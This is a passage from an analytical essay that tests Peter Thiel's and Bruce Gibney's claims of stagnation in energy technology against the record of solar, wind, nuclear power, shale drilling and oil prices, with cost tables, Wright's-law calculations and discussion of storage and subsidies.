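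Nuclear power is old too. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered fission in Berlin in December 1938, and Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago ran the first reactor in 1942. The Soviet Union connected a small reactor to the grid in June 1954, two months after Bell Labs demonstrated its solar cell. Gibney admires the ambition of the age that launched *Nautilus*, the first nuclear submarine, in 1954. The silicon solar cell, which he calls long-established, dates from the same year. Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee ran a molten-salt reactor from 1965 to 1969, though Thiel counts such reactors among the promising new designs.

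Solar power does fairly well if the test is a new working principle. Nearly every other kind of power station spins a generator. Fission was a new source of heat, but nuclear plants use that heat to make steam that drives a generator, as coal plants have since the 1880s. A solar cell has no moving parts. Light knocks electrons loose in a crystal, and an electric field inside the crystal pushes them round a circuit. Like the transistor, it is a semiconductor device. Wind turbines have a weaker claim to being new, since millers used the wind for centuries before Blyth attached a generator.

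Gibney doesn't say which physical limits he means, but solar cells and wind turbines both have limits on their efficiency. An ordinary silicon cell can convert at most about 29% of sunlight, and good panels now reach almost 25%. A wind turbine can capture at most 59% of the energy in the wind that passes through it, and the best ones get close to 50%, so neither technology can become ten times as efficient. But sunlight and wind are free, so the cost of making and installing the equipment matters more than the share of energy it wastes. Nuclear reactors also waste about two thirds of their heat.

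Thiel makes a similar mistake in *Zero to One*, where he contrasts the slow, linear gains in solar efficiency since 1954 with the exponential improvement of Intel's microprocessors. Efficiency can't exceed 100%, while the number of transistors on a chip has no such limit. Price is a fairer comparison. Solar panels became roughly fifty times cheaper, after inflation, between the mid-1970s and 2010. Computing prices fell faster, and solar electricity was still expensive in 2010, but the technology clearly had room to improve.

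A better physical objection is that solar panels produce nothing at night. Michael Barnard replies to Thiel in CleanTechnica's *Gates & Thiel Are Wrong On Energy, But Thiel Is More Wrong* that grid operators can cope by connecting distant regions, shifting demand, building more turbines and panels than they usually need, and adding some storage. He admits that his figure for storage, under 20% of maximum demand, is a gut estimate. Barnard agrees with Gibney that wind and solar improve incrementally, but thinks incremental improvement is enough. Knuth (2018), in *"Breakthroughs" for a Green Economy?*, describes how supporters of clean energy in the technology industry clash over how to achieve it.

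### Solyndra and the seven questions

In the *Zero to One* chapter on clean technology, Thiel writes that investors poured more than $50 billion into the field, and that more than 40 solar manufacturers closed or went bankrupt in 2012 alone. He blames their failure on seven questions that every business must answer:

1. Does it have a breakthrough technology, or only an incremental improvement?
2. Is this the right time to start?
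3. Is it starting with a large share of a small market?
4. Does it have the right team?
5. Can it sell and deliver the product as well as make it?
6. Will its position be defensible in 10 or 20 years?
7. Has it seen an opportunity that others have missed?

He says the striking thing about the bubble was that people started companies without a good answer to any of them.

Most of the questions are about running a company, not technology. Founders Fund had a rule of rejecting anyone who wore a suit to a pitch meeting, on the theory that real technologists wear T-shirts and jeans. Thiel admits that the fund might have reached the same decisions by evaluating each company's technology in detail, but says the rule was quicker. His decision to stay out of clean technology is therefore weak evidence about solar panels.

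Solyndra, a Californian manufacturer that went bankrupt in 2011 after receiving a federal loan guarantee of $535 million, is his main example of bad engineering. It made solar cells in the form of tubes. A tube of diameter d and length L needs a cell of area πdL, but it intercepts only as much direct sunlight as a flat strip of area dL:

dL ÷ πdL = 1/π ≈ 32%

A tube catches about a third as much direct sunlight as a flat panel with the same cell area facing the sun. Solyndra tried to make up the difference with light reflected from the roof below. Its tubes also let the wind through, which made them easy to install, and they needed no purified silicon, which cost over $400 a kilogram at its peak in 2008. By the end of 2011, silicon had fallen to about $30 a kilogram, which removed most of the advantage of doing without it.

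Solyndra is an odd example of incrementalism because it had one of the more original designs on the market and lost to companies that kept refining the ordinary flat panel. Thiel could fairly reply that a breakthrough has to be better, not merely different, but even then Solyndra's case would not show that refinement fails.

Thiel also says, rightly, that the American manufacturers should have asked what would stop China from wiping out their businesses. But Chinese companies drove them out by making much the same product for less, with help from government subsidies, and the low prices that hurt rival manufacturers benefit people who want electricity. Thiel points out elsewhere in the book that airlines create more value than Google but keep almost none of it as profit. Solar technology can also be valuable when its manufacturers don't profit, so their bankruptcies don't show that the technology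 failed.

His exception is Tesla, the electric-car maker led by his former PayPal colleague Elon Musk, which he says got all seven questions right. He thinks Tesla's greatest technological achievement was its ability to combine many components into a superior product, rather than any one part. Electric cars were on the road in the 1890s, and Tesla built its early battery packs from the same type of cell as laptop batteries. So the one clean-technology company that Thiel holds up as a model succeeded by recombining and refining existing technologies. Its cars also use electricity rather than generate it, so its success is little evidence of progress in energy supply.

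Thiel praises Tesla's timing in getting a $465 million loan from the Department of Energy in January 2010, when such a subsidy was briefly possible. Yet in 2011 he told McCullagh that the government seemed to be "only picking losers", and that a few winners would have justified even tens of billions of dollars in spending. Tesla already had its loan by then, and repaid it in 2013.

### How much energy fits in a small space

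Thiel gave another reason in a 2014 interview with the conservative commentator Bill Kristol, published as *Peter Thiel*. He said that the more advanced energy technologies are probably those that produce more energy from a given volume. By that standard, nuclear power still seemed to him like the energy of the future, while "massively distributed windmills or solar panels" seemed "somewhat retrograde". He returned to the idea in an August 2024 podcast. According to a reader's comment on *Thiel on AI and Racing with China*, he said that industry advanced from wood to coal to oil to nuclear power, each taking up less space than the last, and is now going back to natural gas and to solar panels that cover a lot of land.

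This argument mixes two measures. Energy density is the energy held in a kilogram or litre of fuel, and power density is the average power produced per square metre of land. Sunlight and wind aren't fuels that anyone stores in a tank, so energy density doesn't apply to them, and only power density allows a comparison with nuclear power. Typical values look like this, though sites vary a lot:

| Source | Energy density (megajoules per kilogram) | Power density (watts per square metre) |
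|---|---|---|
| Wood | 16 | Less than 1 |
| Coal | 24 | 100 to 1,000, including the mine |
| Oil | 42 | Hundreds or more, depending on the field |
| Natural uranium in an ordinary reactor | 500,000 | About 250, for the plant site |
| Solar farm | No fuel | About 10 |
| Wind farm | No fuel | 0.5 to 1, including the land between turbines |

Thiel is plainly right about uranium, which yields about 20,000 times as much heat per kilogram as coal. Nuclear power's advantage over solar in land use is much smaller, roughly 25 to 1. Solar farms also produce more than ten times as much power per square metre as a forest cut for firewood, so adopting them is not a return to relying on wood. Wind farms appear to need more land than nuclear or solar plants, but turbines and their access roads occupy only a few per cent of it, and farmers can use the rest.

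How much land would solar power need in practice? Americans use about 4,200 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. A year has 8,760 hours, so average demand is:

4,200 × 10¹² watt-hours ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 480 × 10⁹ watts

At 10 watts per square metre, the panels would need:

480 × 10⁹ ÷ 10 = 48 × 10⁹ square metres = 48,000 square kilometres

This is about the area of Vermont and New Hampshire, or 0.6% of the land in the 48 contiguous states. American farmers already use about 120,000 square kilometres to grow maize for ethanol, though the leftover grain feeds animals. The calculation covers only average demand. Meeting demand on winter nights would take extra panels and a lot of storage, and electric cars and heating would raise demand. Even if these needs tripled the area, it would be under 2% of that land.

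Land therefore adds to the cost of solar power, but only slightly in America. At 10 watts per square metre, an acre produces about 355,000 kilowatt-hours a year. Even if a solar company paid $1,000 a year to rent that acre, about six times the usual rent for cropland, the land would add only 0.3 cents to each kilowatt-hour, for which American customers pay around 14 cents. The price of solar electricity already includes the rent, so anyone who objects to both its price and its low power density is partly counting the same cost twice. The price doesn't include spoiled views or lost habitat, and local opposition can stop an otherwise profitable project.

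Density matters much more in crowded places. Singapore uses about 9 watts of electricity per square metre of land, so solar farms of the American type would have to cover nearly the whole country. Energy density also matters in vehicles. *Nautilus* could stay under water for weeks because uranium takes up so little room and needs no air. Jet fuel holds about fifty times as much energy per kilogram as a good battery, which is why airliners don't cross the Atlantic on solar electricity. Uranium doesn't power airliners either, because reactor shielding is too heavy. The shielding would also have been too heavy for the Ford Nucleon, the nuclear-powered concept car of 1958 that Gibney recalls in the manifesto.

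Density is also a poor guide to which older technologies were advances. Hoover Dam, a celebrated engineering achievement of the 1930s, produces less than 1 watt per square metre of its reservoir, though the reservoir also supplies water. Natural gas at ordinary pressure takes up about a thousand times as much room as oil with the same energy, and Thiel seems to count the move to gas as a step backwards. But a modern gas plant turns up to 60% of its fuel's energy into electricity, compared with about 35% for a typical American coal plant, and its exhaust is much cleaner.

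### The case for nuclear power

Thiel made his fullest argument for nuclear power in *The new atomic age we need* (Thiel, 2015), which The New York Times published just before the Paris climate conference. He says that billions of poor people want to live like Americans and that burning coal has been the easiest way to do so. Wind and solar power, he writes, supplied less than 2% of the world's energy and were not growing "anywhere near fast enough to replace fossil fuels". He argues that the United States had a practical plan for carbon-free electricity in the 1960s, and that its grid could have been carbon-free years ago if it had kept building reactors. He also calls support for nuclear power the "litmus test for seriousness" about climate change, which counts against Barnard's claim that Thiel doesn't accept climate change.

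France is good evidence for Thiel's claim about what nuclear power could have achieved. Nuclear power's share of French electricity rose from under 10% in the early 1970s to about three quarters by 1990. No large country has replaced fossil fuels that quickly by any other means.

His account of what went wrong in America is weaker. He says about a hundred proposed reactors were cancelled after years of cost overruns, technical problems and the "bizarre coincidence" of 1979. That year, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania came twelve days after the release of *The China Syndrome*, a film about a nuclear accident. But utilities had largely stopped ordering reactors by then, and they cancelled all 41 that they ordered after 1973. Growth in electricity demand fell from about 7% a year to under 3% after the oil shock, and high interest rates made slow projects ruinous. He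 also says the owners of Ohio's nearly finished Zimmer plant "abruptly" turned it into a coal plant in 1984, but he doesn't mention that regulators had halted construction in 1982 because of shoddy work and missing quality records.

Thiel's comparison of deaths from nuclear power and coal needs correcting, though his conclusion that nuclear power is safer still holds. He compares fewer than 50 reported deaths from the 1986 Chernobyl disaster with 13,000 a year from the smoke of American coal plants. The first figure counts known victims, while the second is a statistical estimate of early deaths across a whole population. Using a similar method for Chernobyl, a United Nations forum predicted up to 4,000 cancer deaths among the people most exposed. Nuclear power is still hundreds of times safer than coal per unit of electricity, but so are wind and solar power.

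An environmental lawyer replied in The New York Times' *Solar or Wind vs. Nuclear* (2015) that Thiel had ignored sabotage and nuclear waste and dismissed the "remarkable gains" of wind and solar power. He also mocked Thiel for calling high cost the most fundamental obstacle to nuclear power. Thiel was probably right about that. Two reactors completed at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, or some $16,000 per kilowatt of capacity, after an original estimate of $14 billion. Nuclear power in America therefore also fails by Gibney's own standard. Uranium's enormous energy density did not prevent the high cost, because fuel is only a small part of what nuclear electricity costs.

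Thiel expects new designs to solve the cost problem if regulators let companies build them, and complains that the rules fit only traditional reactors. Rules surely add to the cost, but they don't explain all of it. Arnulf Grubler (2010) found that building costs also rose during the French nuclear programme, despite a supportive government and standard designs. Thiel's own firm, Founders Fund, has backed a new design that fell short of its claims. In 2014 it invested in Transatomic Power, a start-up that said its molten-salt reactor would get up to 75 times as much electricity from a tonne of mined uranium as existing reactors. After a professor at MIT found errors in the analysis, the company reduced the claim to "more than twice", and it closed in 2018, though no regulator had stopped it.

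Political support for nuclear power is stronger now. Thiel has friends at the top of the Trump administration who share his nuclear vision, according to The Economist's *Peter Thiel doubles down on patriotism in the Trump era* (2025). Technology companies also want reactors for their data centres. *Changing the Landscape for New Nuclear Power* (Deutch et al., 2025) reports that Amazon announced three nuclear projects in October 2024 and led a $500 million investment in the reactor developer X-energy. Thiel stands to gain from this because Founders Fund has backed General Matter, a company that plans to enrich uranium, and he joined General Matter's board in 2025.

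### The price of oil

Thiel often measures progress in energy by the price of oil. In his 2012 debate with Eric Schmidt, in a passage Ngo and Nixon reproduce, he said that a barrel had gone from $2 in 1973 to more than $100, and called this a "catastrophic failure of energy innovation". He hadn't adjusted for inflation. Two dollars in 1973 were worth about $10 in 2012, so the real price had risen about tenfold, not fiftyfold. He was more careful in the 2011 essay, where he claimed that real prices exceeded those of 1979–80. This was narrowly true of Brent crude, the international benchmark, but not of the American benchmark.

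The price of oil depends on much more than technology. Exporting countries roughly quadrupled it between October 1973 and January 1974, though drilling technology had not got worse. China's growth was a major reason it rose again after 2000. Oil also generates less than 1% of American electricity, so its price is a very indirect measure of wind, solar or nuclear power. The price of a barrel also leaves out improvements in how far drivers can travel on the same amount of fuel. New American cars and light trucks went about 13 miles on a gallon in 1975 and about 27 in 2023.

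Still, the measure has some value, because exporters couldn't have kept the price of oil so high for so long if somebody had invented a good, cheap substitute. Gibney's version in the manifesto is better, because he looks for a falling cost of energy but also counts fewer "externalities", harms such as pollution that fall on other people, as progress. By that standard, a clean source of energy can be an advance even if it costs slightly more than coal.

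The result also depends heavily on the dates. The biologist Paul Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive between 1980 and 1990, and he lost. Thiel told McCullagh that Ehrlich would have been winning such a bet since about 1985. The dates matter for oil too. Brent averaged about $112 a barrel in 2012 and $69 in 2025, less than half as much after inflation. If a rising price proved that innovation had failed, this fall should prove that it recovered, and much of the credit would go to a refinement.

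### Shale drilling

That refinement was fracking. Drillers bore down to a layer of shale, turn the drill sideways and follow the rock for a mile or more. They pump in water, sand and chemicals at high pressure to crack the rock, and the sand holds the cracks open so that oil and gas can escape. None of this used a new principle. An American company first fractured a well in 1947, and horizontal drilling was in commercial use by the 1980s. Around 2000, companies in Texas learned to combine the two cheaply.

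In *Zero to One*, Thiel reports that shale's share of American natural gas rose from 1.7% in 2000 to 4.1% in 2005 and 34% in 2013. He says that gas prices fell by more than 70% from 2008, which is about right if measured from that summer's peak, although the annual average fell by less than 60%. He blames clean-technology founders for not foreseeing this. But his own 2011 essay named coal as the likely alternative to expensive oil, and cheap gas was the main replacement for coal in American power stations.

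Shale production also overturned another of Thiel's measures of failure. In 2011 he contrasted Nixon's promise of full energy independence by 1980 with Obama's much more modest target for reducing oil imports. The United States became a net exporter of energy in 2019, and it now produces over 13 million barrels of crude oil a day, compared with fewer than 10 million at its earlier peak in 1970. Gibney thought energy companies were wrong to pursue incremental improvements to old technologies, but shale production, one such improvement, met his standard.

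Thiel had doubts about shale in 2015, after oil prices collapsed. He told Conversations with Tyler that about $450 billion had gone into fracking in four or five years, and wondered whether it could earn a positive return with oil at $50 a barrel. He had also noticed that even with oil at $100, people made much smaller fortunes from fracking than from software, which led him to think fracking was a lesser innovation or "harder to get to work".

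Thiel was right to worry about shale investors. The consulting firm Deloitte estimated in 2020 that American shale companies had spent about $300 billion more than they took in since 2010, and many went bankrupt. But the drilling did raise American oil output, which dipped in 2016, recovered in 2017 with oil at about $50 a barrel, and reached a record in 2018. Competition passed most of the gains to fuel buyers, as it did with buyers of solar panels, so the size of the fortunes made from shale was a bad measure of the innovation.

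## What wind and solar power have done since 2011

Solar power was expensive in 2011, when Thiel called clean tech unaffordable. It is now one of the cheapest ways to generate electricity, though critics disagree about how much that proves. The best long record of costs comes from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body that promotes renewable power and collects data on thousands of real projects. In *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, Dardour, Ayres and Zamora (2026) estimate that electricity from the average new solar farm cost $344 a megawatt-hour in 2011 and $44 in 2025, adjusted for inflation. The cost of onshore wind power fell from $108 to $33 over the same period.

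### The record

The table lists these costs alongside capacity and output. The latest shares of electricity come from *Global Electricity Review 2026* (2026) by Ember, a think tank that favours clean energy, or are calculated from its figures. Prices are in 2025 dollars, and the panel prices and most of the other 2011 figures are approximate.

| | 2011 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, per watt | $2 | $0.10 |
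| New solar farms, per megawatt-hour | $344 | $44 |
| New onshore wind farms, per megawatt-hour | $108 | $33 |
| Solar capacity, gigawatts | 72 | 2,392 |
| Wind capacity, gigawatts | 220 | 1,290 |
| Solar's share of world electricity | 0.3% | 8.7% |
| Wind's share | 2% | 8.5% |
| Coal's share | 41% | 33% |
| Nuclear power's share | 12% | 9% |

Solar panels produce much less power on average than their capacity, because they produce nothing at night and little under cloud. The world's 2,392 gigawatts of panels averaged about 317 gigawatts over the year.

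By Ember's count, renewable sources generated 33.8% of the world's electricity in 2025 and coal 33.0%, the first time in a century that coal came second. Axios' *Solar power drives a renewables inflection point* (2026) reports that the International Energy Agency's figures put coal very slightly ahead. Either way, about half of the renewable total is hydropower and bioenergy, which Thiel wasn't criticising.

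Solar power supplied about 1% of the world's electricity in 2015, and its share rose by almost 8 percentage points over the next ten years. Nuclear power's share grew about as much in its best decade, the 1980s, from 8–9% to about 17%. In a 2014 column that Lynne Kiesling excerpts in *Social and Physical Theories of Technological Stagnation*, Vaclav Smil saw "no technical or financial reason" for renewables to spread faster than earlier fuels, each of which needed 50 to 60 years to become dominant. He may still be right, since he was writing about all energy, not just electricity. Solar power's fast decade also doesn't guarantee further growth, since nuclear power's share hardly grew after 1990.

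Solar output has grown by about 27% a year since 2015. At that rate it would match the world's current electricity use in about ten years, so growth will have to slow. Baumgärtner (2025), in *Dynamic models for clean energy technology diffusion and improvement*, tested published forecasts of when growth will slow and found no reliable sign of the date.

### What the cost figures measure

IRENA's figures are levelised costs, which spread the cost of a power plant over everything it produces:

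levelised cost = (yearly repayment of building cost + yearly running cost) ÷ yearly output

In 2025 the average solar farm cost $667 per kilowatt to build and about $12 a year to run. Each kilowatt of panels produced about 1.45 megawatt-hours a year. If the owners repay the building cost over 25 years at 5% interest after inflation, they pay about $47 a year:

($47 + $12) ÷ 1.45 ≈ $41 per megawatt-hour

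At 10% interest, the repayments rise to about $74 a year, and the same farm's electricity costs $59. Solar and wind farms buy no fuel, so the interest rate affects the cost of their electricity more than it affects the cost of a gas plant's.

China also pulls the averages down, because it builds most of the world's new wind and solar farms and builds them cheaply. Excluding China, Dardour and colleagues' averages are $55 a megawatt-hour for solar and $51 for onshore wind. In the United States, electricity costs $62 a megawatt-hour from new solar farms, $40 from new wind farms and about $53 from new gas plants. So in the country Thiel mostly writes about, solar electricity still costs slightly more than gas, even before the cost of backup. Gas is much less competitive in Italy, Germany and Japan, where it costs nearly $100.

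The cost of coal and nuclear power has not fallen comparably. In 2011 the American government estimated that electricity from new plants would cost, in today's money, about $142 a megawatt-hour for coal and $171 for nuclear. In 2025 the investment bank Lazard estimated $71 to $173 for coal and $141 to $220 for nuclear. Lazard's nuclear range is based largely on the Vogtle plant in Georgia. China builds reactors for perhaps a fifth of Vogtle's cost per kilowatt, so the physics of nuclear power does not require it to be this expensive.

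Batteries, like solar panels, have become much cheaper. Dardour and colleagues put the cost of installing a large four-hour battery at $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage in 2025, 95% less than in 2010. Their 2010 figure comes from a fitted curve instead of actual projects, which makes the 95% less certain. Battery pack prices are better evidence, and they fell by 93% between 2010 and 2025, according to ESS News' *BNEF*, which reports an annual survey by the research firm BloombergNEF.

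Pack prices then rose by 5% in 2026, to $117 per kilowatt-hour, only the second increase since the survey began. Prices of packs for power grids rose by 23%, to $89, according to Joule Post's *Battery Pack Prices 2026 Rise 5% to US$117 per kWh* (2026). Kothari, in *EV And Energy Storage Battery Prices Shot Up For The First Time*, attributes the increase to trade disruptions and soaring demand for storage. BloombergNEF expects prices to fall again in 2027.

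### Thiel's predictions

Thiel was wrong to forecast in 2011 that wind and solar power would stay much more expensive than coal without a dramatic breakthrough. Bruce Gibney was also wrong, at least about generation, to claim that physical limits would stop them from undercutting conventional energy on a large scale. More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced electricity more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market. That comparison covers only new plants, and an old coal plant whose loans are paid off can produce cheaper electricity than either kind.

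Thiel was right about algae, the third technology on his list. ExxonMobil, the last big oil company to pay for research on fuel from algae, gave up in 2023. He was also partly right that the world would turn to coal. Coal's share of electricity has fallen since 2011, but coal plants generate about 15% more electricity than they did then, mainly because of growth in Asia.

Thiel's 2015 complaint that wind and solar power weren't growing nearly fast enough to replace fossil fuels remained true for another decade. In 2025, according to Ember, low-carbon generation worldwide grew by 887 terawatt-hours and electricity demand by 849, so fossil-fuel generation fell by 0.2%. That is a very small fall in a single year, but for the first time this century, fossil-fuel generation fell in both China and India in the same year.

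Fossil fuels still supply well over four fifths of all energy by the usual measure. Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* points out that this measure exaggerates their importance, because it counts all the heat in the fuel, including the large part that engines and power stations waste. An electric car needs much less energy than a petrol car to go the same distance, so clean electricity doesn't have to replace every unit of fossil energy.

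Thiel's view that solar manufacturing is a bad business has held up well. In 2025 Chinese companies often sold panels for about what they cost to make, and sometimes for less.

### How small steps made solar power cheap

In 1936 the American aircraft engineer Theodore Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell by about 20% each time total production doubled. Many other products have followed the same pattern, which economists call Wright's law:

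cost = initial cost × (cumulative output ÷ initial cumulative output)^(−b)

The exponent b sets how quickly costs fall. The learning rate is the percentage fall with each doubling:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

A learning rate of 20% means that b is about 0.32. After ten doublings, cumulative output is 1,024 times higher and the cost has fallen to about 11% of its original level (0.8^10 ≈ 0.107). The first doublings come quickly because a new industry has produced so little, while later ones take enormous factories.

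In a 2008 essay, the Breakthrough Institute, a Californian think tank, put the fall in solar power's cost at 20% for each doubling of capacity. This figure is a fair one to test because it was chosen before most of the fall. Solar capacity grew 33-fold between 2011 and 2025, or slightly more than five doublings, which should have reduced the cost to about 32% of its 2011 level.

| | 2011 | Prediction for 2025 | Actual, 2025 |
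|---|---|---|---|
| Solar panels, per watt | $2 | $0.65 | $0.10 |
| Building a solar farm, per kilowatt | $4,754 | $1,540 | $667 |
| Solar electricity, per megawatt-hour | $344 | $111 | $44 |

All three costs ended up at less than half of what the law predicted. The learning rate would have to be about 32% to match the actual cost of building a solar farm, close to the 34% that Dardour and colleagues estimate from their projects. But anyone can find a rate that fits once the prices are known. Prices also include profit, and panel makers' profits have almost vanished since 2011, so panel prices have fallen somewhat faster than production costs.

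Wright's law doesn't prove that production causes costs to fall, since lower prices also increase production. Béla Nagy and colleagues (2013) tested several forecasting rules on 62 technologies. Wright's law did best, but a rule that assumed costs fall steadily each year did almost as well.

Solar panels became cheaper partly because they need less silicon per watt and silicon itself costs less. Manufacturers used to cut silicon into wafers with a wire and a gritty liquid. They now use diamond-coated wire, which cuts thinner wafers and wastes less silicon as dust. A watt of solar panel contained about 6 grams of silicon in 2011 and contains about 2 grams now. The price of purified silicon also fell from about $30 a kilogram at the end of 2011 to $4.87 in 2025, so the cost of the silicon in each watt fell from about 18 cents to 1 cent.

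Solar cells also improved. Electrons knocked loose by light are easily lost where the silicon meets its metal contacts. The design that now has 88% of the market separates the silicon from the metal with a layer of oxide so thin that electrons can pass through it. A typical panel converted about 15% of sunlight into electricity in 2011, and this design averages 24.4%. A panel of the same size produces about 60% more power, with hardly any more glass, framing or labour. Most panels also now collect light on both sides, and many solar farms turn them to follow the sun.

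Larger factories and automation cut costs further. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik (2018) found that research was the most important cause of the fall in panel costs from 1980 to 2012, but larger factories became almost as important after 2001. Automation has since reached building sites too. Robots mounted 10,000 panels at the Culcairn solar farm in Australia and cut installation costs by 30%.

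Wind turbines became cheaper mainly because they got bigger. The average new American turbine in 2011 had a rotor about 89 metres across and a capacity of 2 megawatts, while the average new Chinese turbine in 2025 had a 200-metre rotor and a capacity of 7 megawatts. The Chinese turbine's rotor sweeps five times the area but drives a generator only three and a half times as powerful, so it can run near full power in weaker winds.

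Between 2010 and 2025, the average cost of building an onshore wind farm fell by 59%, and its average output rose from 27% to 36% of capacity. Together, these two changes would cut the cost of a megawatt-hour from $114 to about $35:

$114 × 0.41 × (27 ÷ 36) ≈ $35

The actual figure for 2025 was $33, so better financing and cheaper maintenance mattered much less.

None of these improvements needed a new working principle, and they may be running out. The cost of solar electricity has hardly changed since 2023, though this is partly because of higher interest rates. Panels and inverters (which convert the current for the grid) now make up only about 35% of the cost of building a solar farm, so even free panels wouldn't halve it. In IRENA's model, building costs fall by another 47% by 2035 for solar farms, but by only 19% for onshore wind. Baumgärtner also expects solar power to get cheaper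 and thinks wind power may soon reach its lowest possible cost.

Silicon solar cells can convert at most about 29% of sunlight into electricity. The best cells with a layer of perovskite, a different kind of crystal, on top of the silicon convert almost 35%. The perovskite absorbs mostly blue light and the silicon mostly red. Manufacturers hope to sell these cells widely within two years but have yet to show that they last outdoors.

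### Whether cheaper is enough

In 2016, Michael Barnard wrote in CleanTechnica that clean electricity was a "solved problem" and that what remained was political will, manufacturing and steady improvement. He expected wind and solar power eventually to supply up to 75% of the world's electricity, and he was right that they would keep getting cheaper. He also counted low-carbon jet fuel as solved, though he admitted that it cost more than ordinary jet fuel. By that standard, Bell Labs solved solar power in 1954. But solar power became useful on a large scale only because later refinements made it cheap, so those refinements were a large part of the solution.

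Solar power gets a mixed result under Thiel's rule that a new technology should be ten times better than its closest substitute. Solar electricity is nearly eight times cheaper than it was in 2011, and solar panels are about twenty times cheaper. But solar electricity isn't close to ten times cheaper than electricity from gas, which serves a household equally well.

The price of solar power does not seem to have changed Thiel's mind. In August 2024, when solar power was already about as cheap as it is now, he again called it a step backwards, according to a listener.

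### Storage and backup

A levelised cost does not account for when electricity is generated, so a megawatt-hour at noon in June counts the same as one on a January evening. The solar panels in a region all produce at about the same time, so each new solar farm lowers the midday price for all of them. In parts of Europe and Australia, that price is now often zero or negative. IRENA's cost figures leave out this loss of value and the cost of new power lines and backup plants.

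Batteries solve part of the problem. In December 2025 Ember argued that they had become cheap enough to make solar power available on demand, according to Energy-Storage.news' *Battery storage system prices continue to fall sharply* (2025). At the Al Dhafra complex in the United Arab Emirates, developers plan to combine 5.2 gigawatts of panels with 19 gigawatt-hours of batteries to supply 1 gigawatt day and night for about $70 a megawatt-hour. IRENA estimates that electricity from such systems cost $54 to $82 a megawatt-hour at very sunny sites in 2025, down from more than $100 in 2020. That is cheaper than electricity from new gas plants in Germany or Japan, but those countries get less sun, so the same systems would cost more there.

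These estimates also assume only 95% reliability. A system that fell short 5% of the time would do so for the equivalent of 18 days a year, while American grid planners usually aim for no more than one day in ten years. The last few per cent are by far the most expensive. In *Levelized Full System Costs of Electricity*, Robert Idel (2022) estimated what it would cost to meet all of Texas's demand with storage and only one or two sources. He got $413 a megawatt-hour for solar power, $225 for wind and solar together, $122 for nuclear power and $40 for gas. When he let another source supply the last 5%, the figure for wind and solar together fell by more than half. Batteries have since become much cheaper, and no grid has to use only one or two sources, but his results show how misleading the cost of generating a single megawatt-hour can be.

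Storing solar power for the winter is harder than storing it for the night. Dardour and colleagues acknowledge that batteries cannot save summer solar power for the winter months, when many northern countries use the most energy. A battery charged daily by a solar farm can sell its stored electricity 365 times a year, while one that holds summer power for winter can sell it only once, so it would have to earn hundreds of times as much from each sale.

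Battery capacity is also still small. Ember estimates that the world installed 250 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2025, enough to move 14% of that year's increase in solar output from midday to other hours. Those batteries could supply the world's electricity for about four minutes. Chile and Australia added enough storage to move more than half of their increase in solar output.

For now, the backup is mostly gas, coal and hydropower. With this backup, a country can get a large share of its electricity from wind and solar power, but it has to keep paying for plants that stand idle much of the time. Thiel's defenders are right to count that as a cost of wind and solar power. The cost rises as wind and solar power's share grows, so an estimate that is accurate for a grid with 10% solar power will be too low for one with 60%.

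### The Breakthrough Institute against the solar optimists

The Breakthrough Institute has made many of the arguments that Thiel's defenders need, though it doesn't defend him itself. Breakthrough Journal's *Solar and Nuclear Both Must Live. Energy Technology Fanaticism Needs to Die* replies to economics writer Noah Smith, who had called the institute a "minor comic villain" in the history of energy, and to futurist Ramez Naam, who had accused it of "terrible solar projections".

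The institute says it never made projections of its own, but cited official ones that turned out much too low. It says those forecasts came before the size of China's industrial programme was clear. It also notes that in a 2008 essay it proposed spending large amounts of public money to make solar power cheap, three years before Naam first wrote about falling solar costs. Even so, Smith and Naam were closer to the truth about how far solar power would spread. The institute replies that solar power can be a great success without being able to run most of the economy.

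Its main evidence is a 2013 comparison of German solar subsidies with Olkiluoto 3, a Finnish reactor that was years late and billions over budget. It calculated that the reactor's electricity would cost about a quarter as much as the solar electricity. The reactor opened in 2023 and supplies about a quarter of Finland's electricity. Finnish industry now pays about two thirds less for power than German industry, and Finland's electricity is about eight times cleaner than Germany's.

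The comparison is fair for Germany's early solar panels but not for new ones, because the average cost of new solar power has fallen by almost 80% since 2013, enough to close a fourfold gap. Finland also paid less than the full cost of its reactor. The French company Areva had agreed to build it for a fixed price, so Areva and the French state absorbed much of the overrun. Wind farms supply about another quarter of Finland's electricity, so Finnish prices are poor evidence against renewable power.

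### Subsidies and Chinese factories

Thiel's defenders can also say, with a lot of truth, that government money brought down solar prices. Germany committed hundreds of billions of euros to renewable power, which created a market for panels when they were still expensive. Chinese local governments and state banks then gave manufacturers cheap land and loans, and Chinese companies now have more than 90% of the world's capacity to make panels. Cheap coal power also helped these manufacturers. The United States has restricted imports from Xinjiang, a major source of silicon, because of evidence of forced labour.

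Solar panel prices fell by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024, which Dardour and colleagues attribute mainly to too many Chinese factories competing for sales. Prices may not stay this low, because investment in clean-technology factories has roughly halved since 2023 and China stopped refunding value-added tax on exported panels in April 2026.

But most of the fall in the cost of solar farms came before the panel glut. By 2022 the cost of building one had fallen by 80% from its 2011 level, to $954 per kilowatt. If panels tripled in price, a farm that now costs $667 per kilowatt would cost about $870, still less than in 2022. Subsidies can hide what a product costs, but they can't make wafers thinner or cells more efficient.

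State support would also be a strange reason to exclude solar power from the list of real advances, because governments paid for much of the early work on jet engines, rockets and nuclear reactors, all of which Thiel counts as progress. The institute defends Germany's subsidies as a way to make a new technology cheaper, although it considers the country's energy policy a disaster. It argues that subsidies should end once a technology can compete, and in 2020 it began calling for America to phase out tax credits for solar and onshore wind power. It says Naam still wants larger and longer subsidies, though solar power shouldn't need them for long if it is as cheap as he thinks.

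### Why household bills haven't fallen

American households paid about 11.7 cents for a kilowatt-hour in 2011 and about 17 cents in 2025, which is hardly a change after inflation. Anyone who expected cheap solar panels to lead to cheap electricity has reason to be disappointed. Thiel judges technology by whether people become better off, so for him this may be the most important objection.

Part of the explanation is that wind and solar power supply just under a fifth of American electricity. If they cost 3 cents a kilowatt-hour less than the plants they replaced, the average cost would fall by only about 0.6 cents. Roughly half of a household's bill covers power lines, local equipment and other costs that cheaper generation doesn't reduce, and some of those costs have been rising.

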